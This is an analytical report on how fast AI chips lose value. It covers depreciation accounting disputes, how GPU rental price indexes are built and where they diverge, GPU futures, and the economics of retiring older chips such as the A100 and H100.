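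In the main accounting change of 2026, Microsoft (2026) said on its July earnings call that it was extending the assumed life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. It left the life of its servers unchanged. Microsoft expected almost no benefit to operating income, but the change lowers its reported capital spending because of how accounting rules classify leases. A lease that covers most of a building's life counts as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capital spending. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which it excludes. Its forecast of capital spending for 2026 fell from about $190 billion to $175 billion, as Quartz (2026) reported, although its building plans hadn't changed. Estimates of how much compute Microsoft is adding need to correct for this if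 they rely on capital spending.

### Burry's $176 billion

In social media posts in November 2025, Burry accused Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle of overstating how long their equipment will last. He wrote that this would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice one of the more common frauds of the modern era. He estimated that by 2028 it would inflate Oracle's profits by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%. According to National Law Review, Burry was comparing the lives in the accounts with a hardware replacement cycle of two to three years.

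Parker declined to endorse the total without a model that connects each year's purchases to a depreciation schedule. A simple model is enough to show what the number requires. Suppose the companies buy $100 of equipment in the middle of each year, expect no residual value, and use straight-line depreciation. By the end of 2028 they would have recorded the following charges:

| Equipment bought in | Six-year life | Three-year life | Two-year life |
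| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 | $42 | $83 | $100 |
| Mid-2027 | $25 | $50 | $75 |
| Mid-2028 | $8 | $17 | $25 |
| Total | $75 | $150 | $200 |

If the equipment really lasts three years, a six-year schedule understates depreciation by $75 for every $100 of yearly purchases. For the total understatement to be $176 billion, the five companies together would have to buy about $235 billion of equipment a year, or $141 billion if it lasts only two years.

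By 2026, spending had exceeded these amounts. Microsoft alone spent $41 billion on capital expenditures between April and June, about two thirds of it on short-lived assets, mostly CPUs and GPUs. At that rate, just one of the five companies would spend about $110 billion a year on short-lived assets. If the chips last three years, Burry's total is now too low.

But the total also depends on two things besides the assumed life, the first of which is how fast spending grows. A company that had bought the same amount of equipment every year for a long time would report the same total depreciation with either life, because the shorter life would raise the yearly charge on newer servers but end the charges on older ones sooner. The understatement appears while spending is rising and reverses if spending levels off. Equipment from mid-2026 would add no depreciation after mid-2029 on a three-year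 schedule, but would add $17 a year until mid-2032 on a six-year one.

The other is residual value. Burry's comparison treats the equipment as worthless or nearly worthless after two or three years. If it were still worth half its cost after three years, the two schedules would give the same yearly charge, as with the $60,000 server. So a three-year replacement cycle would not prove the accusation unless the old chips were also worth very little to anyone else by then. Resale and rental prices are evidence of what they are worth.

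### The replies

Nvidia responded in a memo that CNBC reported on November 25, 2025. It argued that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because they have seen GPUs last and stay in use that long. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if buyers came to believe that GPUs don't last that long. According to Rajgopal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

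Older chips support the claim that GPUs can work for a long time. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) lists several generations that Google and Microsoft withdrew from their clouds seven to nine years after launch, none of them because the chips had stopped working. Individual chips may have served for less time, because the companies may have bought some of them well after launch.

SiliconANGLE describes how a GPU could stay useful for AI for six years. It trains large models in its first two years, runs finished models for users in the next two, and does less urgent work such as batch processing in the last two. But SiliconANGLE expects faster chip releases to push the hyperscalers' assumed lives from six years towards five. Many of the companies it covers are sponsors, so this prediction is slightly more informative than its defence of long lives.

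Under accounting rules, a chip's life is simply how long the company will use it, but critics often mean something else. Fortune (2026) reported Brightman's argument that the true lives of AI hardware are much shorter than five or six years. On this view, a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its operating costs, its depreciation and the cost of capital. As the H100 example showed, however, a GPU already bought is worth renting out for anything above its running costs. A GPU could therefore fail Brightman's test after three years and still be in use after six, in which case both sides would have their facts right and the accounts would follow the rules.

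The accusation of fraud is the weakest part of Burry's case. The companies publish the lives they use and the effect of each change on profit, and auditors review them. Cooper adds that a company that assumes too long a life eventually has to report higher charges, or losses on equipment retired early, as Amazon did. This gives managers some reason to avoid overlong estimates, but not a strong one. Cooper concedes that companies may leave disposal losses out of the adjusted profits they present to investors, and in a fast-growing company the effects of an overlong estimate can take years to show.

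### What an outsider can learn from a useful life

A useful life is the average time that management expects to keep equipment in service and is willing to defend to an auditor. The average can hide large differences between types of equipment. A company that replaced its GPUs after four years and its ordinary servers after eight might fairly report six years for the two together. Microsoft's range of "two to six years" is wide enough to be accurate for almost any plan.

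Managers also have reasons to prefer a long useful life. Clapham thinks even conservative finance chiefs felt pressure to follow competitors that had extended their estimates. Shortening an estimate lowers reported profit, so Amazon's decision to do so in 2025 is more persuasive than another extension would have been, even though it covered only part of the equipment.

Rajgopal warns that old chips still working doesn't prove that the accounting is right, or that the investment earned enough to justify its cost. Straight-line depreciation assumes that a chip loses value at an even rate, but a chip that earns most of its income in the first two years needs larger charges early on, however long it stays in service. The rules would allow larger early charges because companies may use any systematic and rational method. Equal yearly charges are only an industry convention.

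CoreWeave and Oracle use a six-year useful life in their accounts, but that is not a forecast of six years of steady rent. Using the same figure to estimate the cost of a GPU-hour would assume that rents stay steady for all six years, which is disputed.

A new US standard will require Microsoft to show how much depreciation is in each main line of expenses, including research, starting with its annual report for fiscal 2028. But it won't require the company to report a separate useful life for AI chips.

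## What has happened to GPU rental prices, and how well are they measured?

Rental prices show how long chips keep their value more directly than the useful lives in company accounts do. In 2025 rents were falling, and SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts criticised any cloud company that depreciated its GPUs over six years. By spring 2026 rents were rising, and a six-year life looked easier to defend. The published indexes show the same broad movements, but they often differ on the price itself, sometimes by a third, and on what happened in a particular month.

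### The long fall and the rise of early 2026

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives three measures of H100 prices going back to 2023. One is the range of one-year contract prices from the firm's monthly survey, and another is a composite that averages many kinds of price.

| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – | – |
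| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | – | $6.62 |
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| April–June 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.50–3.00 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | Sold out | $2.83 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |
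| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

Measures of H100 rental prices in 2023 differ. Late that year, the composite was above $6 an hour, while a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour. The middle of the contract range fell 44% from early 2023 to October 2025, to $1.70.

While rents were falling, providers had plenty of unrented GPUs and cut prices to rent them out before newer chips arrived. Demand for H100s held up in late 2025, although most of the industry had expected their rents to drop further once Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply, became common. SemiAnalysis attributes this demand to growing use of trained models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download and run.

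By March 2026, half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had none left. Customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon. Some renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and others sublet parts of their clusters. The big AI labs made the shortage worse by renewing contracts on their old clusters while they waited for new ones, which kept the older chips off the market.

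The one-year contract price rose by about 40% between October and April, but the composite hardly moved, so it did not reflect the shortage.

### The rest of 2026

Published price changes for the rest of the year cover different months and kinds of rental. Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, gave one set in a 2026 theCUBE interview, *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. The B200 figures are also Silicon Data's and come from a December 4 Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

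| Chip | Kind of price | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100, H100 and B200 | Neocloud, on demand | Up 15–20% between January and Li's interview |
| H100 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | Up 39%, December 2025 to April 2026 |
| H200 | Completed rentals (Ornn) | Down 16%, November 11 to 23 |
| B200 | Spot | Up 28%, May to November |
| B200 | One-year contract | Up 22%, May to November |
| B200 | Two-year contract | Up 14%, May to November |

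The H200 entry covers only a short retreat from a peak, so it is not comparable with the others.

Rental prices for older chips rose much less than those for the B200 in the second half of the year. H100 indexes were at about $2.64 in late May, and the neocloud transaction index that EconoTimes reported was at $2.74 in mid-October. These may not be the same series, but if they are comparable, the H100 price rose only about 4% in five months. Silicon Data's B200 index rose 23% in less than three months, from $5.62 at the end of August to $6.94 on November 19.

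### How the indexes are built

In one week in late 2026, four indexes listed the rental price of a B200 at between $6.62 and $8.92 an hour. Much of the difference comes from what each index includes.

| Index | Prices used | Kind of rental | Providers and weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon Data | Mostly listings | Spot and on demand | Neoclouds and marketplaces; hyperscalers in a separate series |
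| Ornn | Completed rentals | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 | Survey replies, checked against deals | One-year contracts | More than 100 providers, buyers and sellers |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Online prices, plus the survey for the H100 | Spot, on demand and contract | All types, with most weight on hyperscalers |
| Platts | Daily assessments | On demand and interruptible | US market |

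Silicon Data publishes its indexes every US business day. *Silicon Data GPU Rental Index*, an unofficial guide, describes them as based on tens of thousands of rental listings from clouds, brokers and marketplaces, with outliers removed. dxFeed, which helps distribute the indexes, instead describes the data as "standardized transactional data". The difference matters because a listed GPU may no longer be available.

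The choice of providers has an even larger effect. The guide puts the H100 at about $2.60 an hour for neoclouds and $7.40 for hyperscalers in mid-2026. Weighting the two groups equally would give an average of $5.00, while giving hyperscalers a fifth of the weight would give $3.56. Silicon Data avoids this problem by publishing separate prices for the two groups.

SemiAnalysis' composite mixes them and gives hyperscalers more weight, but its latest H100 value is only $2.82. It could hardly be so low if it relied on hyperscalers' list prices. SemiAnalysis prefers sources whose prices move with the market, so the hyperscaler prices it uses are probably mostly spot prices.

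The composite also has safeguards against bad data. Each provider contributes at most one price an hour. If a source stops reporting, the index reuses its last price for a limited time. The index also rejects jumps that look implausible and blends in new survey results gradually. These rules stop one faulty listing from moving the index, but they can also delay or hide a real jump. This may partly explain why the composite stayed flat while contract prices rose.

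Platts, the commodity-pricing arm of S&P Global, launched GPU prices on December 1, 2026. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese article on the launch, reports that Platts publishes 16 prices a day. The H100, H200, B200 and B300 each have separate prices for on-demand and interruptible rental, given in dollars per GPU-hour and in dollars per million output tokens (the pieces of text that models write). Separating the two kinds of rental should make these prices easier to interpret than an average that mixes them, but by early December they had only a few days of history.

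Samples of advertised prices can be quite small. The median advertised price for an H100 in mid-October was $3.53, almost 30% above the transaction index, but it was based on 36 listings from 34 providers.

The gap between Silicon Data's and Ornn's prices also changes over time. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of an article by the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe, gives Ornn's B200 price as $9.07 on November 23, up 48% since late August. That implies a late-August price of about $6.13, only 9% above Silicon Data's. By late November, the gap had grown to 31%.

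If the indexes differed only because one covered better-equipped clusters, the ratio between them should have stayed roughly constant. The widening gap suggests that listed prices lagged behind the prices of completed deals, or that more of Ornn's deals came from customers who needed GPUs urgently.

### The H100 indexes that diverged in May 2026

Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 an hour in May 2026 and then fell 18% to $2.63. Silicon Data's H100 index rose slowly and steadily to $2.64. Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, posted a chart of both indexes late that month. According to the unofficial guide, news stories about falling GPU rents were based on Ornn's index.

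The guide suggests that Ornn covers a narrower part of the market, where a few unusual deals can move the average, and that Silicon Data's steadier line better reflects the true market price. That may be right, but the guide strongly favours Silicon Data, and a steady index isn't necessarily accurate, since an index of listings will also be steady if providers rarely update them.

Both indexes could be correct. Suppose 100 providers list H100s. Ninety advertise them at $2.60 but have none left, and ten still have some at $3.20. The average listing is $2.66, but every completed rental is at $3.20 because nobody can rent from the other ninety. When the ninety have GPUs again, new customers go back to paying $2.60, so the transaction index falls by 19% although no provider has changed its price.

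That pattern looks much like May's, but a handful of odd deals in a small sample could produce the same spike. Knowing how many GPU-hours were behind each day's price would help distinguish the two explanations. SemiAnalysis' contract survey can't settle the question, because a brief spike in short-term rents need not affect the price of a one-year contract.

The two indexes did agree on the price at the end of May, so an estimate of about $2.63 for a neocloud H100 at that point was fairly safe. But a claim that rents had just fallen by 18% depended entirely on which index was used.

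### What the indexes leave out

The largest gap in the data is private contracts lasting four or five years, which SemiAnalysis describes as a very large share of the neocloud market. A five-year contract for 24,000 GPUs covers as many GPU-hours as 1,875 one-year contracts for 64 GPUs each. If a market consisted of only these contracts, an index that included all the smaller ones would still miss half the GPU-hours sold.

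SemiAnalysis estimates the hourly price of large deals from what it knows about them, but sells the detailed results to subscribers. Even someone who had the contract would find it hard to compare a single hourly price with an index, because a large deal is a different product from 64 GPUs rented from a neocloud with technical support. AI labs often choose the storage, networking and processors in these large clusters, and usually run their own software on the bare machines.

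Payment terms also affect the effective price. SemiAnalysis' contract prices generally assume that the customer pays 25% in advance. At a 10% interest rate, paying a quarter of the rent at the start instead of evenly over the term costs the customer the equivalent of about 1% of the total rent on a one-year contract and 6% on a five-year one. Two five-year contracts with the same hourly price could therefore differ in effective cost by several percent if only one requires prepayment.

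The indexes also exclude chips that companies use themselves rather than rent out, which do much of the computing at Google and Meta. The main GPU indexes don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips either.

### SpaceX's price cut and the 50,000 H200s

In late November 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents by up to 35% and that Anthropic was giving up about 50,000 H200s. The reports include 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) in Taiwan and an English-language article in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). They trace back to the same note, which SemiAnalysis sent to institutional clients on November 24, so they don't independently confirm one another.

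According to Cailianshe's account of the note, SpaceX lowered its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15.00–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying. The cut removed most of the premium that small customers had been paying because GPUs were scarce.

SpaceX may have cut its price because the market was falling. Ornn's B300 index had peaked at roughly $14.30 in mid-October, close to SpaceX's old price, and had fallen to $10.87 by November 23. SpaceX also had its own reason to cut early, since it rents mostly on short contracts and expects many of NVIDIA's next chips in 2027.

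IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports only that Anthropic may not renew its rental of the H200 cluster. Many headlines implied more than this, and some accounts say Anthropic had decided not to renew or had already handed the cluster back. SpaceX was offering the chips for rent from early 2027, so Anthropic was probably still using them in November.

The price was about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price of $6.53 for an H200 that week. Some of the difference could be a discount for the size of the deal or for waiting until 2027, but it suggests that SpaceX expected H200 rents to fall. At $5, the whole cluster would earn about $180 million a month, far less than the $3.1 billion that Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX each month from December.

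Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied on November 28. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported that he said prices were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, which suit large training runs. He added that SpaceX's average price per GPU was rising.

This largely confirms the cut for small customers. The rising average is less informative, because SpaceX could also have raised it by renting out more of its newest and most expensive chips, without raising any price. Musk also said Anthropic would very probably keep renting from SpaceX and wanted far more capacity. Earlier in November, though, an Anthropic executive had told analysts that the lease would not continue past the middle of 2027.

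### Had rents turned by early December?

Short-term Blackwell rents had fallen from their peak. By November 23, Ornn's index was down 24% since mid-October for the B300 and 8.8% since November 8 for the B200. SemiAnalysis, which had seen rents rising weeks earlier, told clients that "we are starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown".

Other reports suggested that supply was catching up. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in recent weeks. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers said that some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate from June that shipments of new AI chips would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New US rules against Chinese companies renting advanced chips in Southeast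 Asia could also send some of that hardware back to the American market.

Demand had become harder to judge. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell. Data from Ramp, which manages spending for tens of thousands of US businesses, show that these businesses' spending on tokens jumped 42% in July, but grew only 1.5% over August and September combined and 1.65% in October. Growth then recovered somewhat, and spending in the week to November 15 was 12% higher than a month earlier.

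If businesses use more AI without paying much more for it, AI companies will eventually find it harder to pay higher rents. But B200 rents rose steeply in the same months this spending slowed, so the effect is not immediate. Ramp's customers also account for only part of the demand for GPUs, which includes training and research.

The next week, to November 28, the B200 rose to $9.52, the H100 and H200 also rose, and the B300 fell to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis didn't conclude that the market had peaked. Its model assumed about $12 an hour for a GB300, and it considered new Blackwell projects profitable even at SpaceX's reduced prices.

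Contract prices might have given a clearer answer, but the available comparison is too coarse. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) notes that Silicon Data's May and November figures come without exact dates. The six-month rise they show could easily hide a fall in the last week of November.

On this evidence, the B300 had clearly become cheaper, while the B200 had slipped from its peak and partly recovered. On November 23, the B200 still cost 48% more to rent than in late August. These declines could have been the start of a longer fall or only a pause after a very steep rise. A sustained drop in one-year contract prices would be much stronger evidence that the market had turned.

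### GPU futures

A futures contract lets two parties agree now on the price of a later transaction. CME, the largest US futures exchange operator, announced in May 2026 that it would offer futures based on Silicon Data's indexes, subject to regulatory review. The Full FX's *CME to Launch Compute Futures* describes separate contracts for the H100 and B200, each representing one month's rent. At $6.94 an hour, a B200 contract would be worth about $5,070. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), CME's main rival, has also moved into GPU futures.

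CME aimed to start trading on October 5, 2026, if the US futures regulator allowed it, according to Spheron (2026). Spheron's guide quotes prices for November 28 but still gives October 5 as a target, so it doesn't establish that trading had begun.

The contracts settle in cash rather than GPU-hours. Suppose a start-up plans to rent 1,000 B200s next March and buys 1,000 March contracts at $7 an hour. If the index averages $8 that month, the start-up receives about $730,000, which covers the extra rent. If the index averages $6, it loses that amount on the futures but saves the same amount on rent. In both cases it pays about $7 an hour.

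This hedge works only if the start-up's own rent moves with the index. From late August to late November, Silicon Data's B200 index rose by $1.32, while Ornn's rose by $2.94. A customer who paid prices like Ornn's but had hedged with Silicon Data's index would have recovered less than half of the increase. The hedge would also help little in a month like March 2026, when providers had no GPUs to rent at any advertised price.

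Once futures trade for many months, their prices form a forward curve. Silicon Data already publishes one, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as the industry's "collective expectation" of future on-demand prices. As well as expectations, the curve reflects how much buyers and sellers will pay to avoid risk. Expectations still influence it more than they influence forward prices for oil, because nobody can store a GPU-hour. Traders can buy oil now and store it, which keeps the price for delivery next year from rising too far above today's.

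According to SiliconANGLE, long contracts on the same curve aren't always cheaper than on-demand rentals, because some companies will pay more than the current rate to be sure of getting GPUs. A forward price above today's might therefore reflect expectations of rising rents, or just buyers' worries about shortages. If heavily indebted neoclouds were more worried than buyers, they might accept a forward price below the rent they expected.

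The B200 contract prices from May and November give a rough idea of what such a curve might show. Suppose one-year and two-year contracts both cost $100 per unit of computing in May. By November, the one-year price had risen to $122 and the two-year price to $114. A two-year contract covers the same first year, so its second year must cost about $106 for the average to be $114. The price of the first year had therefore risen 22%, but the price of the second only about 6%.

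The calculation ignores interest, and the starting prices are made up, but it suggests that buyers and sellers expected much of the 2026 increase to be temporary. It can't show whether they were right. In late 2025, most of the market expected H100 rents to keep falling, so a forward curve drawn then would probably have sloped down, even though rents were about to rise.

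## How fast do AI chips really lose value?

A GPU can lose value because it breaks, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply, or because fewer people want to rent GPUs. The first two problems get worse as a chip ages, but demand can recover. Even as the chips aged, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by about 40% between October 2025 and April 2026.

### Breakdowns and resale prices

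Few owners publish failure rates. The best-known count comes from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times and faulty GPU memory 72 times. If each fault had destroyed a different GPU, Meta would have lost GPUs at a rate of about 9% a year. The real rate was probably lower, since some faults need only a restart or a repair. Even at 9% a year, about 75% of the chips would still work after three years and 57% after six.

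Brightman (2026), in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, argues that chips have a short economic life but agrees that old ones "rarely fail physically". He gives no data for this, though the chips that Google and Microsoft withdrew seven to nine years after launch still worked. Owners haven't published a measured failure rate for GPUs in their fifth and sixth years, which would be much better evidence.

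Resale prices show a faster decline. The A100 cards that Cao and colleagues found selling for 16% of their launch price had lost an average of 27% a year, close to the 30% annual fall in the price of new computing power. By then, a six-year straight-line schedule would have valued the cards at only about 3% of their launch price, less than they were selling for. Two prices six years apart can't show whether most of the loss came early or late.

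### Comparing old and new chips on the same day

A chip's rent depends on the market price of computing and on how much useful computing the chip supplies compared with its rivals. Changes in one chip's rent over time combine both effects. Dividing its rent by a newer chip's rent on the same day removes the effect of the market price, because a shortage or glut affects both rents.

In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed neocloud deals. Silicon Data's B200 index was probably at about $6.35 then, judging by its values for late August and mid-November. A B200 therefore cost about 2.3 times as much to rent as an H100, which matches the ratio of their dense 16-bit speeds. Reasonable readings of the indexes put the price ratio between 2.2 and 2.4, so the H100 cost between 3% more and 5% less per FLOP than the B200.

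That discount is surprisingly small, given that NVIDIA unveiled the B200 two years after the H100. If the price of computing had fallen by 30% a year and rents had followed, the H100 would have been about half as expensive per FLOP and would have rented for about $1.37.

The result depends on the index. Comparing Ornn's late-November B200 price of $9.07 with the October H100 price would give the H100 a 31% discount, but the two prices come from different months and possibly different parts of the market.

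The ratio of B200 to H100 rent also rose during the year. Silicon Data's figures imply that the B200 rented for about $5.40 in May, about twice the H100's $2.64. By October the H100's rent had risen 4% but had fallen about 12% relative to the B200's, so the chip was ageing even though the rising market kept its rent from falling.

The A100, an even older chip, looks more expensive still per FLOP. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists the rental company Massed Compute's October 8 prices as $1.38 an hour for an A100 and $2.73 for an H100. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast but cost only twice as much, so A100 customers were paying 60% more per FLOP. If the listed H100 was the slower plug-in card, the premium was just over 20%. Customers with small jobs may not mind, because they can't use an H100's full capacity and the A100 is cheaper by the hour.

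### Memory, low precision and inference

FLOP are a poor measure of how useful a chip is for inference. To produce each token, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, so it often waits for data instead of calculating. The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory, but it can run Llama 70B up to 1.9 times as fast, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*.

The table compares the B200 with both older chips, using the memory figures in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

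| B200 as a multiple of | H100 | H200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense 16-bit speed | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Memory size | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Memory bandwidth (data read per second) | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Hourly rent | 2.3 (mid-October) | 1.4 (Ornn, late November) |

Customers seem to have been paying for memory, because the H200's rent was much closer to the B200's than its speed would suggest. However, Ornn's H200 price had just fallen 16% in 12 days and may still have been unusually high. The H100 column doesn't help show what customers were paying for, because the B200 is better than the H100 by about the same factor on every measure.

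Counting memory thus leaves the H100 without a discount, and low-precision arithmetic can make it twice as expensive per operation as the B200. The B200 can do 9,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, while the H100 has no 4-bit mode and can do 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. For a model that works well at 4 bits, the B200 is therefore about 4.5 times as fast for 2.3 times the rent. Zheng and colleagues find that the price of computing at each chip's lowest precision has fallen by about 41% a year, compared with 30% at 16 bits.

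The gap can be even wider for AI agents, which send a model long and growing conversations. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays real coding sessions on different chips. On the open-weight model Qwen3.5, the B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar of ownership cost as the H100.

The B300's lead is smaller per dollar of rent, because in late November it rented for about four times the H100's October price. If a B300 costs 1.5 times as much to own as an H100, roughly the ratio of the B200's server price to the H100's, then its lead per dollar of ownership cost implies that it does 18 times as much work. That would be about 4.5 times as much work per dollar of rent.

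The older chips' results varied across other models. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar when serving few users at once, but it ran short of memory under heavy load. The H100 and H200 both struggled with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Quilici and colleagues blame the model's size, but also say that NVIDIA and the maintainers of the serving software hadn't focused on tuning that software for these chips. An old chip can therefore lose value because engineers stop optimising software for it.

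*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for agentic inference grew almost twice as much as 8-bit computing capacity, which grew 2.6 times.

These growth rates give a rough estimate of how much better the new chips are. If the world started with 100 units of each kind of capacity and retired none, it added 160 units of computing and 360 units of agentic inference. Each new unit of computing therefore brought 2.25 times as much inference as an old one.

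The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 8 bits. If it also had the typical new chip's advantage per unit of computing, it would do about five times as much agentic inference for 2.3 times the rent. This estimate is rough because the new chips included TPUs and B300s, and the old ones weren't all H100s.

Renting an H100 cost about as much as renting a B200 per unit of 16-bit arithmetic, but probably at least twice as much for the same work serving large models to agents. People who rented the H100 anyway either had work that gained little from a newer chip or couldn't get one. This weakens SiliconANGLE's argument that GPUs can move from training to high-end inference in their third and fourth years. The newest chips have their biggest advantage in inference on the largest models, so old GPUs may have to move to smaller models and batch work sooner.

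### When to retire an A100

As with the H100, an owner with spare power capacity should keep an A100 as long as it rents for more than it costs to power and maintain.

Zheng and colleagues' energy figures imply that an A100 draws about 400 watts at full speed and a B200 about 1,000. The rest of an H100 server adds about 30% to the power its GPUs draw, and adding the same share to the A100 gives 0.52 kilowatts. At the electricity price and 80% occupancy used earlier for the H100, that power costs 6 cents per rented hour. If upkeep is 25 cents, as for the H100, the total is 31 cents, though that upkeep figure is probably too high for a cheaper server.

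At a rent of $1.38, the A100 earns $1.07 more than it costs to run. Its rent could fall by 78% before the owner should switch it off. Even if the rent fell by 30% a year, it would take just over four years to fall that far, and by then the A100 would have been on the market for ten years.

Scarce power makes the test harder, because an A100 uses power that could run a newer chip. Newkirk and colleagues report that waits for a grid connection exceed five years in some regions. Brightman gives the example of a full 50-megawatt data center that doubles its computing by switching to chips with twice the performance per watt. The owner should compare the rent from the old chips with what new chips would earn from the same power, minus the cost of the new chips.

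One B200 uses about as much power as 2.5 A100s. The table assumes that a B200 costs $75,000 with its server, that the owner's cost of capital is 10%, and that rents stay at their October 2026 level. It leaves out the cost of the building, which the owner already has. All figures in the table are per rented hour.

| Use of the same power | Rent | Power and upkeep | Cost of buying the chip | Left over |
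| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep 2.5 A100s | $3.45 | $0.78 | – | $2.67 |
| Buy a B200 that earns for four years | $6.35 | $0.53 | $3.38 | $2.44 |
| Buy a B200 that earns for six years | $6.35 | $0.53 | $2.46 | $3.36 |

If the B200 will earn for four years, the A100s are worth keeping as long as they rent for more than about $1.29 an hour. If it will earn for six, that threshold rises to about $1.65. At the listed price of $1.38, the A100s are therefore worth keeping in the first case but not in the second. An owner who expects chips to have short lives has less reason to replace old ones, because the replacement would also have to pay for itself quickly.

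Owners who serve agents themselves have a stronger reason to replace old chips than these rents suggest. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf benchmark mainly measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported a 20-fold lead on this benchmark for the GB300 over the H100's generation. If a company's own models showed a similar gain per megawatt, replacing even H100s would make sense where power is the limit.

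### Three years or six?

Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, estimates that AI hardware has an economic life of about three years. He writes that H100 rents fell from peaks near $8 an hour in 2024 to below $3 by late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. In his model, a GPU earns rent for 60% of the year, loses value evenly over five years and must return 8% on its remaining book value. Tully (2026) reports in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* that the H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, a return of −34%.

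Each return is the year's profit divided by the book value at the start of the year, so we can infer the model's other inputs from these results. The returns in both years are consistent with a purchase price of about $32,500. At that price, a $36,000 profit in year two would require a rent of at least $8.50 an hour, but one-year contracts cost only about $2 to $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023 and in 2024. The early profits are therefore much too high for an owner who rented out chips on these contracts.

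The year-four loss is probably exaggerated too. With yearly running costs of $2,510, it implies a rent of about $1.07. Brightman says in a note that the figure below $1 comes from the spot market, and that index prices were still between $2 and $3 in December 2025. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35, his model would show a profit of about $2,300.

But $32,500 is also too low for a GPU with its share of the server, network and building. If the installed price is $50,000, the H100 needs to rent for about $2.68 to cover its full cost in year four. The October price of $2.74 was barely above that, though this is still a better result than Brightman's.

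Resale prices are also evidence against a three-year life. Cao and colleagues report that a used H100 cost $18,500 in March 2026, or 57% of the $32,500 that Brightman's figures imply for a new one. Brightman's five-year depreciation schedule would leave 40% of the original value after three years.

Brightman estimates that, if the hardware has a three-year life, only about $215 billion of the hyperscalers' projected $650 billion of capital spending in 2026 would be a net addition to their capital. The rest would replace hardware that had lost its value. The same fraction doesn't apply to computing power, because all the new chips add to the total if the owners have enough electricity to keep the old ones running.

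On the other side, the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, cited Ornn data in which GPU rents were 9% to 143% above a six-year straight-line schedule. On that schedule, a chip's rent would fall each year by a sixth of its starting value.

Whether a chip's rent has fallen faster than straight-line depreciation depends on the date of the comparison as well as the chip. In SemiAnalysis' data, one-year H100 contracts cost about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023. If that rent fell in a straight line to zero over six years, it would be $1.76 in October 2025 and $1.50 in April 2026. The middle of the actual range was $1.70 in October and $2.40 in April, so rents went from 3% below the line to 60% above it in six months. Rents above the line don't guarantee a profit, because the starting rent may have been too low to repay the purchase price with interest.

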